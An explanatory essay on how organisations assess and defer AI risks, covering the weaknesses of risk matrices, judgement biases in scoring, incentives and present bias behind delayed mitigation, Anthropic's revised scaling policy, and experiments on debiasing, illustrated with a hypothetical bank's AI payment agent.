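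Cox's most serious result is that a risk matrix can do worse than random guessing when risks are either frequent and mild or rare and severe. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain this with a matrix that rates frequency and severity as either low or high. A hazard that is low on both is a low risk, and one that is high on only one is a medium risk. In their example, frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, "high" starts at 0.5, and the two always add up to 0.75. A hazard with a frequency of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is a low risk, and their product is 0.14. A hazard with a frequency of 0.1 and a severity of 0.65 is a medium risk, but the product is only 0.065. Every medium risk in this example has a smaller product than every low one, so someone who used the matrix to decide which of two such hazards was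 worse would always be wrong, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

Real risks often have this pattern, because organisations work hardest to prevent the worst events and so make them rare. The bank's three risks have it too. To test how much it matters in practice, Vatanpour and colleagues used Canadian data to place 12 infections spread by blood transfusion on a matrix. The more severe infections were much rarer (the rank correlation was −0.81). The matrix still correctly separated the medium risks from the low ones, although the risks it called low differed by a factor of 1,000. It produced a wrong ranking only when the researchers added hypothetical infections, with figures generated from a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that Cox was right in theory but that the practical problem was limited in this case. The study covered only 12 hazards, and the researchers assigned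 the severity scores themselves.

### From a judgement to a score

People often describe a risk in words before placing it on the grid. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 members of the public sentences from American intelligence reports containing phrases such as "very unlikely", and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. They compared each answer with the official range by dividing the overlap between the two ranges by the total span they covered together. For example, "very unlikely" officially means 5 to 20%. An answer of 1 to 15% would share 10 of the 19 percentage points covered, an overlap of 53%.

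The average overlap was 32% when people saw only the words and 66% when the official range followed in brackets. A link to a table of definitions helped much less. People were least consistent about "unlikely", a word that probably appears in most risk registers. The participants were not risk professionals, but training may not solve the problem. Wintle and colleagues cite research in which weather forecasters who had learned a fixed scale still interpreted its terms differently depending on the context.

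Official scales also differ. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 60 to 90% to NATO and 66 to 100% to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC uses "very unlikely" for anything under 10%, so an engineer who followed its scale could call C's 0.5% "very unlikely". A risk manager who followed the American intelligence standard would read this as at least 5%. C's likelihood score would rise from 1 to 3 and its rating from 5 to 15, which would put it at the top of the register. The misunderstanding would happen to give the right ranking here. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* summarises research in which readers generally overestimated low probabilities and underestimated high ones, so vague wording may raise C's rating more often than A's.

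A score already in the register can influence the next one. In the classic demonstration of anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, argue that a colleague's estimate or a preliminary analysis constrains later AI risk ratings in the same way, but they report no experiment on this. Anchoring doesn't always appear. After their main experiment, Wintle and colleagues asked people what the phrases meant to them personally, and those who had seen the official ranges gave much the same answers as those who had not.

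Last year's score is a much better starting point than a number from a wheel, but analysts may adjust it too little when the model or its permissions have changed. The matrix makes this error harder to notice, because an analyst who doubles C's probability from 0.4% to 0.8% still enters a score of 1.

A study of AI safety ratings suggests that people may not think about likelihood and impact in turn, even though scoring them separately is meant to make them do so. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists, who had spent 90 minutes practising with shared definitions, to rate 360 AI responses to messages about mental health. Differences between the responses accounted for only about 16% of the variation in ratings of the likelihood of harm and about 19% of the variation in severity ratings. The rest came from disagreement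 and error, and the raters disagreed most on some of the most dangerous subjects, such as suicide. Their likelihood and severity ratings had a correlation of 0.91, which Jafari and colleagues take as a sign that the psychiatrists were relying on one overall impression of risk.

These figures may have other explanations. A very bad response may be both more harmful and more likely to cause harm. One psychiatrist's ratings also averaged above 4.7 out of 5 on both scales, which left little variation for the others to agree with. But if risk managers do merge the two scales, they will misjudge risks like C, because it is very low on one scale and very high on the other.

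Committee discussion can also distort probability estimates. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch had people judge the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer, and they agreed with the actors about a third of the time. Later research on group polarisation found that discussion tends to move a group further in the direction its members already favoured. Suppose five members of the bank's risk committee privately put C's probability at 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 2%. The average is 0.58%, well above the 0.2% at which the mitigation pays for itself. If the chair opens with 0.1% and the others settle close to it, the committee will decline the mitigation without learning why one member's estimate was 2%.

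Some movement towards a colleague's estimate is sensible, since that estimate is evidence. It stops being useful when group members discard their own information before sharing it, which is why Delphi studies collect estimates privately first.

### What reaches the board

Reports to executives usually have to be short, and the uncertainty is easy to cut. The analyst from earlier thinks C's probability is either 0.01% or 1% and cannot say which is more likely, but the analyst's summary gives the average, about 0.5%. The risk manager turns this into a likelihood score of 1, and the board sees a rating of 5 in an amber square. The mitigation saves only $10,000 if the lower probability is right, and $1m if the higher one is. A board that sees only the amber square has no reason to ask for a test that would settle the question. Such a test would be worth up to about $95,000 to the bank, because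 half the time it would avoid spending $0.2m to save $10,000.

Knowledge can also be spread across teams that never combine it. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that organisations systematically underestimate risk when each part sees only a fragment of it, and that this helped cause the Challenger accident. At the bank, the AI team knows how often the agent misreads instructions, the payments team knows that someone has raised the limit, and the operations manager knows that nobody watches the payments at night. Each could truthfully enter a minor problem in the register, and the $200m loss would appear only if someone combined the three.

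Kroll and colleagues also describe cultures in which people hide bad news. Their example is Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department ran a stress test that showed the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. The department then changed the risk model's core assumption about how deposit income responded to interest rates. About two and a half years later, losses on bond sales set off the run that destroyed the bank. Changing an assumption after an unwelcome result can be right if the assumption was wrong, but the change should require independent evidence. Like the research on drift at AI companies, the paper relies on well-known disasters and contains no new measurements.

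Someone with authority over all three of the bank's teams could combine the fragments, but some companies may have no such person for AI. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports on a survey by IANS, which sells security research, and Artico Search, which recruits executives. Of the 514 chief information security officers who answered the questions on AI, between 15% and 19%, depending on company size, said no single executive was accountable for AI governance. Only 21% of companies with revenue of $10 billion or more, and 9% of smaller ones, had a fully working board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI.

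The survey does not establish Hinton's conclusion that nobody does the job at up to one in five companies. A company with no single accountable executive may share the work between several, and a security chief may not know about every arrangement. Only 73 respondents came from the largest companies, so the figure for that group could easily be off by eight or nine percentage points. The survey also did not cover whether companies with one accountable executive rank their AI risks any better.

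### One answer, copied ten times

Software can spread a mistaken judgement further. Many companies use compliance platforms on which staff answer questions about their own security, and some of these copy an answer to similar questions under other laws and standards. *The Amplifier Effect* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works on two EU-funded platforms for small businesses. When someone answers a question, the software copies the answer and its supporting document to every linked question, including those linked only through other questions. An AI assistant can suggest new links. In one example, an employee says that a risk assessment covers known vulnerabilities and attaches a scan, and this answer then supports four claims under three sets of rules. If the scan covered only one of the product's three components, all four claims are wrong.

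Kekatos and colleagues estimate that 1 + k(F − 1) claims rest on one answer, where F is the number of sets of rules and k is the average number of links per question. With four sets of rules and an average of three links, ten claims rest on one answer.

They established the copying by inspecting the code of the two platforms, which they describe as their own. The tenfold figure is a theoretical upper limit. They also scored 13 products, including these two, for exposure to the problem, but they relied on public information for the other 11 and did not try them. They propose a way to measure whether people answer too favourably, but they have not used it, and they did not observe any users. The software would copy a cautious answer in the same way, so it makes a company look safer than it is only if the original answers are too favourable.

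### Counting factors instead of guessing

Murphy and Matthews want to replace overall impressions with a list of 64 factors that an assessor can check. To rate the likelihood of a biased decision, the assessor asks whether anyone has tested for bias, whether the application is new and how often such incidents have happened before. The factors fall into seven categories, such as data risks and third-party risks, and each counts towards either likelihood or impact. As a rule of thumb, a rating starts at 1 and rises by one level for each relevant factor. If a system that could expose sensitive data has many users, very sensitive data and very valuable data, those three factors would raise its impact to at least 4 out of 5. Executives could then look at the evidence for each factor instead of trusting a single number.

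Murphy and Matthews have not tested the method and say it needs testing in real organisations. Two other studies suggest that scoring by factors can at least make people more consistent. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, eight people rated 21 factors for each threat, and a formula turned each person's ratings into a severity band. Pairs of raters got the same band 92% of the time, though this figure is not adjusted for chance agreement. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) had two assessors score 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They agreed exactly on 60% and were within one level on 97%, but random scores would be within one level about 62% of the time. They disagreed mostly when a document described a safeguard but nothing showed it was in force.

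Consistent ratings can still be wrong, and the method still requires much of the judgement that Murphy and Matthews hoped to remove. Assessors have to decide which factors are relevant and how to count one that is only partly present. Counting each factor as one level also assumes that they all matter equally. If the bank found only two relevant impact factors for C, it would rate the impact of a ruinous $200m loss at 3 out of 5. Murphy and Matthews allow assessors to adjust such a result, and say that ratings should ideally rest mainly on expertise, with the factors as support.

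Their formula for the final score also keeps the old problems. It is

likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness ÷ 5)

where each part is a rating from 1 to 5. The formula still multiplies ordinal scores, so Cox's criticisms apply to it. It is also very sensitive to what people think of their own controls, which they may judge too kindly. Raising control effectiveness from 3 to 4 halves the score, and a 5 reduces any risk to zero.

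### Why organisations keep the matrix

Vatanpour and colleagues do not want organisations to give up risk matrices, and say they know of no workable alternative for risks with no data on frequency or severity. A matrix is cheap and quick, and people from different departments can use it together. It can also start a useful discussion of what might go wrong. In their view, the danger is that organisations treat a risk's coloured square on the matrix as the decision.

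People may find a matrix harder to read than it looks, however. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, tested 2,699 members of the British public with questions about flood risks. In the first of two experiments, people who saw a standard matrix answered an average of 7.6 out of 18 risk-comparison questions correctly, and people who read a short text answered 7.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. Changing the labels helped more. Each category stood for a likelihood or impact about five times that of the one below, and people who saw the labels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 averaged 10.4, against 7.6 for those who saw 1 to 5. The new labels still would not rank C above the bank's other two risks, though, because multiplying them gives all three a score of 625.

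Whether a matrix is better than no ranking depends on what the organisation would do without one. Suppose the bank can afford only one mitigation. If it went by the problem its staff see most often, it would choose A and lose $0.11m. If it used the matrix, it would choose B and gain $0.05m, which is better than A but less than the $0.08m it would gain on average by choosing at random. If it calculated expected losses, it would choose C and gain $0.3m.

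Defenders of the matrix can fairly object that the calculation gives false precision because it relies on a probability for C that nobody can support with data, while the matrix requires only a judgement of whether that probability is below 1%. But mitigating C is justified if its probability is above 0.2%, and the lowest category cannot show whether it is. The bank could keep the matrix for sorting the register and still ask for an estimated range, in percentages and dollars, for every risk in the top impact category. In this example, only one of the three risks would need the extra work.

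## Why action on a recognised risk is deferred

A bank can notice a risk, estimate it well, rank it correctly and still leave it untreated. For example, its register might have had the note "mitigation planned for next year" beside risk B, the leak of customer data, for three years. The bank may in effect have accepted the risk, in which case someone can explain why the mitigation isn't worth $0.2m. It may be waiting for information, in which case it has a question, someone working on the answer and a date for the decision. Or it may have drifted, with everyone agreeing that the mitigation is a good idea but nobody buying it. Psychologists have several explanations for drift. But competition, managers' pay and the fact that much of the harm falls on other people could cause the same delay without any bias, and the evidence from AI companies fits that explanation at least as well as the psychological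 ones.

### Costs now and benefits later

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. A simple model multiplies all future costs and benefits by the same fraction, however far off they are. Suppose B's mitigation costs $0.2m now and saves an expected $0.25m next year, and the fraction is 0.7. The saving then feels like $0.175m, which is less than the cost, so the bank waits. Buying the mitigation a year from now looks better because both amounts are in the future, so the cost feels like $0.14m and the saving like $0.175m. The bank sincerely plans to buy it next year, but when next year comes, the cost is immediate again and the bank puts off the purchase for another year.

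Present bias differs from ordinary impatience in that the plan changes when the time comes to carry it out. A bank that valued money 30% less for each year of delay would also refuse to pay now, but it wouldn't plan to pay next year either, because it would value the cost at $0.14m and the saving, two years off, at $0.12m.

With a fraction of 0.7, the bank turns down any yearly mitigation that saves less than about 1.4 times its cost. It would still buy the one for risk C, the runaway payments, which saves 2.5 times its cost. One-off repairs are more vulnerable to delay, as the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin showed in a 1999 paper on procrastination. Suppose a $0.2m repair would save $0.08m in each of the agent's ten remaining years, or $0.8m in all. Repairing the agent now feels worth 0.7 × $0.8m − $0.2m, or $0.36m. Repairing it next year loses one year's saving but puts off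 the cost, and feels worth 0.7 × ($0.72m − $0.2m), or $0.364m. The bank therefore waits, and does so again each year for the same reason, until the repair is no longer worth making. The delays lose it $0.6m, although each looked slightly better than acting. If the bank realised that it would delay again next year, it would make the repair now, because repairing the agent in two years feels worth only $0.308m.

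The fraction of 0.7 is probably too low for a typical person. In an experiment published in 2015, the economists Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger had students divide tedious tasks, and separately money, between earlier and later dates. They estimated the fraction at about 0.9 for work and 0.97 for money. At 0.9, B's saving would feel like $0.225m, so the bank would buy the mitigation. It would wait only if the fraction were below 0.8. A bank that can borrow also has little reason to be present-biased about money. The case for present bias is stronger for staff time, since someone has to stop doing this month's work to install the safeguard.

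EY (2025), an accounting and consulting firm, surveyed 975 executives about measures for responsible AI, and fewer than 2% said they had no plans to adopt them. A company that reports such plans may have present bias and keep postponing them, but it may also be about to act or want to sound responsible. Checking a year later how many of their plans the same companies had carried out would help distinguish these explanations.

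### Leaving things as they are

Status quo bias is a preference for an arrangement because it is the current one. In 1991, Raymond Hartman and two colleagues reported a survey of Californian electricity customers, who chose between combinations of reliability and price. Of those with a reliable supply, 60% preferred to keep it, and 6% preferred the less reliable service at a 30% lower price. Of those with the less reliable service, 58% preferred to keep it, and 6% wanted the reliable one for 30% more. Some of this may have been sensible adaptation, because people who expect power cuts buy torches and generators. But it suggests that a bank could get used to running its agent without a safeguard it would have kept if the agent had come with one. The bank can check for this bias by asking whether, if it already had the mitigation for B, it would remove it to save $0.2m a year. If it would neither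 remove the mitigation nor buy it, and switching costs little, its decision depends on its starting point.

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. In 1990, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent it but could kill some children. Many refused the vaccine even when it would kill fewer children than the disease. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb argued in 2003 that the method of questioning had exaggerated this reluctance. If the bias does carry over to a bank, a manager might reject a payment filter that would prevent large losses because it would sometimes block a customer's house purchase, even though that would do less harm. The manager may also be right to expect more blame for a blocked purchase than for a loss that nobody prevented.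 In that case, the people assigning blame are biased, and the manager is responding to an incentive.

Escalation of commitment is putting more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put into it. In 1976, the organisational psychologist Barry Staw had 240 business students play a finance executive at a fictional company. Half of them chose which of two divisions should get $10m for research, and the other half learned that someone else had chosen. They then read that the chosen division had done well or badly, and divided another $20m between the two. Students who had picked a division that then did badly gave it about $13m on average. In the other three conditions, the chosen division got an average of between about $8m and $9.5m. Spending more on a struggling division isn't clearly a mistake, since it may need the research most, but that doesn't explain why students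 gave it more when they had made the earlier choice themselves. Staw attributed the difference to a wish to justify that choice.

Software projects seem prone to escalation, in which people continue a project despite signs of trouble. In a 2000 paper, Mark Keil, Joan Mann and Arun Rai surveyed auditors of information systems and estimated that 30% to 40% of projects showed some escalation. They tested four explanations, including self-justification and managers pursuing their own interests at the company's expense. The explanation that best distinguished escalated projects from others was that people push on when they seem close to finishing. In matching experiments that Keil and other colleagues ran in Finland, the Netherlands and Singapore, people were also more willing to continue a troubled project if more money had already been spent on it.

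Suppose the bank has spent $3m on its agent and is a month from launch when a tester finds that only a redesign would rule out runaway payments. The bank can't recover the $3m whatever it decides, so that spending shouldn't affect the decision. Being close to launch is a better reason to continue, because little remains to be spent, but this reasoning leaves out what the flaw could cost after launch.

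### Policies on paper and deadlines in practice

In September 2026, EY (2026) published a survey of 202 senior executives responsible for AI at American public companies worth more than $1 billion, and said it showed an "AI governance gap". The consultant Mark Neely (2026) summarises the main figures in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*. Almost all the companies (98%) had formal AI governance policies, but 47% of respondents acknowledged that their company had at some point bypassed governance to meet a deployment deadline, and 36% said it had had an AI incident with material negative effects. Of the companies that put deployments through a formal assurance review, 92% found problems, and the reviews led to changes in deployment decisions.

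EY sells audits, assurance reviews and risk consulting, so it gains if executives conclude that they need more of them. John McLain, who leads the firm's technology-risk work on AI, co-wrote its account of the survey, *AI governance has entered its next phase* (Jackson and McLain, 2026). With 202 respondents, the 47% could easily be off by seven percentage points. It also counts a company that skipped one form once the same as a company that skips one every month. However, the figure may be too low, because Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, describes the 47% as those who know of a bypass, and some of the others may not have heard of one.

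The 92% figure doesn't measure how serious the problems were, and companies may send their riskiest systems for review. Still, if reviews usually find something, skipping one means launching with faults that never enter the register, even as deferred.

EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reports a March poll in which 85% of technology leaders put speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting. That preference is not in itself a sign of bad judgement, because exhaustive vetting would include work that costs more than it saves, such as the mitigation for the bank's risk A. Managers seem to want both speed and control. In a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at large companies, reported in Pogorelec's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026), 87% said AI projects needed faster approval for the company to stay competitive. Of that group,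 91% also wanted approval and monitoring to be more effective. Across the whole survey, 45% put strong governance and responsible use among their highest priorities, and only 26% included deploying AI as fast as possible. Someone who values governance in general but skips it the week before a deadline could be showing present bias, or could be responding to a bonus that depends on the deadline.

### A developer revises its safety promises

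Anthropic provides the best-documented recent case of a developer retreating from a safety commitment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would need stricter safeguards. The policy implied that Anthropic would pause development if it could not implement them in time. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that commitment.

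Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, because models came close to them and no test showed whether they had crossed. Governments had acted slowly and had come to favour competitiveness over safety. The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company alone, and the research organisation RAND had described one of the security standards as "currently not possible". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a company statement that also cited "heightened competition".

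*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, set out the argument that if Anthropic paused alone, less careful developers could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund thought the new policy made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse. But they noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard and had promised regular public risk reports. On balance, they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

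Some commenters on the forum LessWrong were harsher. They were replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post in which Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision of Anthropic's policy, defended the changes. One commenter said Anthropic employees had stated more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Another said the change broke a promise that people had relied on when choosing their careers. A third pointed out that the company's leaders stood to make a great deal of money. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and that political support for slowing AI had fallen well short of his hopes.

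From outside, this looks a lot like present bias. In 2023 Anthropic made a promise that would be hardest to keep years later, and it revised the promise as that time approached. But an unbiased company would also have revised it if it had expected governments and competitors to follow and they had not. A footnote in the old policy let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors did not match them, which suggests that it had foreseen the problem. Records from 2023 of what its leaders expected to do in that case would be better evidence than what they say now.

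The revision also did not stop the company from delaying training. According to its version history, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. In November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company had put off training its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns. The delay was a real sacrifice, but it does not show what the company would do if a rival were about to overtake it. Other developers have also loosened their commitments. Delaware Public Media's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that an outside review found leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

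### Deferral without bias

An Anthropic executive, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Game theory supports this reasoning. Suppose two companies each decide whether to launch now or wait three months to finish a safeguard. The table uses invented figures to show one company's profit. An expected $1m in accident costs has been deducted from the profits for launching now.

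| | Rival waits | Rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | $8m | $2m |
| Company launches | $10m | $5m |

Each company earns more by launching, whatever its rival does, so both launch and earn $5m each, although they would have earned $8m each by waiting. Neither company has misjudged anything. Even if a safety team proved that accidents would cost twice as much, both would still launch, because launching would earn $9m if the rival waited and $4m if it launched, still more than waiting would earn in either case.

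Companies have some reason to think that delaying AI adoption costs them revenue. In a survey of 950 business leaders by the consultancy Grant Thornton, 58% of organisations with fully integrated AI reported revenue growth, compared with 15% of those still running pilots (Axios, *The work AI boom is outrunning oversight*, 2026). Growing companies can also afford more AI, so the AI may not have caused the growth. In the same survey, three quarters of boards had approved major AI investments, but 48% had not set expectations for governing them.

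An organisation has less financial reason to act on an AI risk when other people would bear much of the harm, so it matters whether those vulnerable to the risk are also those responsible for it. Suppose a leak would cost a bank $5m and its customers another $15m, and a stronger mitigation costing $0.4m would cut the probability of a leak from 10% to 5%. The mitigation would save the bank an expected $0.25m and its customers $0.75m. Declining it is correct for the bank's shareholders, but leaves the bank and its customers $0.6m worse off combined. If a new law made the bank pay half of its customers' losses, the bank's expected saving would rise to $0.625m and it would buy the mitigation, even though its estimate of the probability had not changed.

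Managers' interests can differ from their company's in the same way. Suppose spending $0.2m on C's mitigation would cost the manager $10,000 in bonus, and a runaway payment would cost them $1m in future earnings. Halving C's probability is worth only $2,500 a year to the manager, who therefore defers a mitigation that would gain the bank $0.3m. In a survey of about 400 financial executives published in 2005, John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal found that 55% would make a similar choice, delaying a new project to meet an earnings target even at a small cost in value.

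Many specialists think incentives are a large part of the problem with AI. In a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods would not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. If organisations know how to prevent an incident and don't, ignorance is a poor explanation. But the statement doesn't rule out drift, which also leaves known remedies unused.

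### When waiting has value

Waiting can be the best decision even for an organisation that bears all the costs. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck argued in the 1990s that a company may do better to delay an investment that looks profitable today if it can't recover what it spends and will soon know more.

Whether the bank should wait before mitigating C depends on how long the wait would be. The analyst thinks C's yearly probability is either 0.01% or 1%, with equal chances, and a test could show which is correct. Buying a year's mitigation now gains $0.305m on average. If the bank waits for the test, it will buy only if the probability is 1%, and will then gain at a rate of $0.8m a year for the rest of the year. There is a 50% chance of that result, so waiting gains an average of $0.4m multiplied by the fraction of the year left after the test. Waiting is therefore slightly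 better than buying now if the test takes ten weeks ($0.32m), but clearly worse if it takes six months ($0.2m).

This assumes the bank can't get its money back. If it could cancel the mitigation and recover the unused part of the fee, it should buy now and cancel if the test is reassuring. The losses may also be much harder to reverse than the spending, because a runaway series of payments could ruin the bank. The bank could reduce that danger by lowering the agent's payment limit until the test result arrives.

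Information about AI may also come too late to be useful. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out whether its models made biological weapons easier to produce. The results were ambiguous, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. The company says it applied stricter safeguards in the meantime. An organisation that waited for clear evidence before treating the risk could have left it untreated through several generations of models.

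### How to tell the explanations apart

An organisation that defers action because it needs information should decide soon after getting it, while one that is drifting will probably raise another question. Bias is harder to distinguish from incentives because both can keep delaying action after good information arrives, but the organisation should respond differently to some other changes depending on which is the cause.

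| Change | If incentives explain the deferral | If bias explains it |
|---|---|---|
| The bank becomes liable for customers' losses | It buys the mitigation | It may buy too, if the saving becomes large enough |
| The supplier installs the mitigation now and bills the bank next year | Little changes | It buys (present bias) |
| The bank can sign a binding contract today for a mitigation that starts next year | It declines | It signs (present bias) |
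| The mitigation comes switched on, and the bank can cancel it for a refund | It cancels | It keeps it (status quo bias) |
| A new manager with the same bonus takes over | Little changes | The new manager is readier to stop and fix the agent (escalation) |

Liability is not a decisive test for present bias, because a present-biased bank also responds to a larger saving. Delayed billing can also mislead, because a manager whose bonus depends on this year's costs will welcome a bill that comes next year, even without present bias. That test therefore needs managers whose pay doesn't depend on the annual budget. None of the AI governance surveys described here made such a comparison.

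Incentives and bias can also cause deferral jointly. Suppose present bias leads the bank to multiply future amounts by 0.85. It then values B's $0.25m saving at $0.2125m, which is still more than the $0.2m cost, so it pays. Now suppose the bank has no present bias, but installing the mitigation delays a launch and immediately costs another $0.03m in sales. The total cost of $0.23m is still less than $0.25m, so it pays again. With both the bias and the lost sales, the $0.23m cost exceeds the perceived saving of $0.2125m, and the bank waits. Removing either one would change the decision.

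One company's bias can even make deferral rational for another. Suppose accidents would cost each company that launches an average of $3.5m, rather than the $1m assumed in the table of profits. Launching while the rival waits would then earn $7.5m, less than the $8m from waiting together, so two well-informed companies that trusted each other could both wait. But if one is optimistic and still believes the $1m figure, it will launch whatever the other does. The other then earns $2.5m by launching and $2m by waiting, so it launches too, although it knows the true average cost of accidents.

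## Which remedies have been tested, and how well they work

An organisation can try to reduce these errors through debiasing or choice architecture. Debiasing means helping decision-makers recognise and correct their own biases, for example by sending the bank's managers on a training course about optimism. Choice architecture means changing how an organisation presents or arranges a decision so that a bias has less effect, for example by having the bank's supplier deliver every agent with a low payment limit already switched on. Both approaches have worked in experiments, but most of those experiments tested individuals on problems with a known right answer, and very few tested anything like a risk committee.

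### Two approaches that nobody has compared

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) reviewed 100 experimental studies published between 1986 and 2022. Of these, 62 tested choice architecture, 32 tested debiasing and 6 combined the two. Each approach had some success against every broad category of bias, but no study compared one approach with the other. The review included only studies from journals of at least average influence. Journals tend to prefer positive results, so the published studies probably overstate how well these remedies work.

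Half of the studies took place in laboratories and 29 in the field, which included settings such as the snack shelf beside a shop's till. Only 5 of the 32 debiasing studies were in the field. Only two studies of any kind looked at groups, although groups make many of the important decisions in organisations.

Fasolo and colleagues suggest debiasing early in a decision, when nobody yet knows the best option, and for complex or unfamiliar problems. They suggest choice architecture for routine decisions where someone has already worked out the better option, and for organisations whose staff have little time or leave often. These suggestions are based on where researchers had used each approach and still need testing, but they fit the bank's situation. Once the bank has decided that every new agent should start with a low payment limit, a default is a good way to make sure each one does. It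 can't settle whether risk C, the runaway payments, deserves a $0.2m mitigation, because someone has to decide that before choosing the default.

### What training achieves

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reports the best-known training experiments. In two experiments, 481 people either played a detective game for about an hour or watched a half-hour video. Both the game and the video explained three biases and how to counter them, but the game also gave players practice and feedback on their own mistakes. The first experiment covered confirmation bias (favouring evidence that supports what one already believes), the bias blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than others) and the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their character instead of their situation. The second covered anchoring, representativeness and the assumption that other people think as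 we do. The table shows how much bias scores fell, on average, from a test taken before the training.

| Training | Fall straight afterwards | Fall two or three months later |
|---|---|---|
| First game | 46% | 35% |
| First video | 19% | 20% |
| Second game | 32% | 24% |
| Second video | 26% | 19% |

These are large effects for an hour of training. However, everyone received some training, so part of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test twice. Repeated testing can't explain why the games mostly did better than the videos, since people were randomly assigned to one or the other. The training didn't cover availability, optimism or framing.

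A test also gives people an obvious cue to watch for bias, which they don't get in a working day. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) removed that cue in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. They offered the first game to business students in Paris, who also solved a case in one of their ordinary classes without knowing that the two were connected. In the case, modelled on the decision to launch Challenger, each student had to decide whether a racing team should compete on a cold day. One chart showed the temperatures at which the team's engines had failed, and another showed the races without failures. Students had to compare the two charts to see that the engine would almost certainly fail in the cold.

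Of the 108 students who had not yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. A rough 95% interval for the difference is 2 to 24 percentage points. Some copies of the paper say that training made students 29% less likely to race, but these percentages give 19%. The students had picked their own training dates, so the more careful ones may have signed up earlier. To check this, Sellier and colleagues looked only at students who trained within three days before or after the case. The difference was larger in this group, where 48.0% of those already trained chose to race, compared with 72.7% of those not yet trained. The result is encouraging, but most of the trained students in the full sample still chose to race.

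Training also seems to help people who assess risks for a living. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, gave a 40-minute session to 71 analysts who prepare a European country's national risk assessment, and to 118 students. Confirmation bias fell in both groups, on questions about national risks and on unrelated ones. The analysts started out less biased than the students, so results from students may not apply to professionals. Because both groups received the training, the study can't rule out that practice caused the improvement. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, reports that two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence.

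*Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making* (Borowa, Rebouças de Almeida and Wiese, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the work of an AI team. It concerns software architecture, which involves deciding how the main parts of a system fit together. The researchers recruited pairs of people who had worked on the same system and randomly chose one person from each pair to attend a one-hour workshop. The workshop taught participants to list several solutions and name at least one drawback and one risk of each. Later, both people in each pair suggested improvements to their system while thinking aloud, and researchers who didn't know who had attended the workshop marked the biased statements.

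In the 16 pairs analysed, 50% of the untrained people's arguments were biased on average, compared with 23% of the trained people's. Optimistic statements fell from 3.1 to 1.1 per person, and statements showing anchoring fell from 4.1 to 2.8. Confirmation bias also fell, but not significantly, and two of the trained people had a higher share of biased arguments than their untrained partners. The researchers counted a preference stated without reasons as anchoring, so the workshop may partly have taught people to give their reasons aloud. They did not measure whether the trained people designed better systems.

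An earlier trial suggests why training one person may not be enough. When Borowa and colleagues let pairs discuss their system, one participant held back opinions because their partner, a superior, dominated the conversation.

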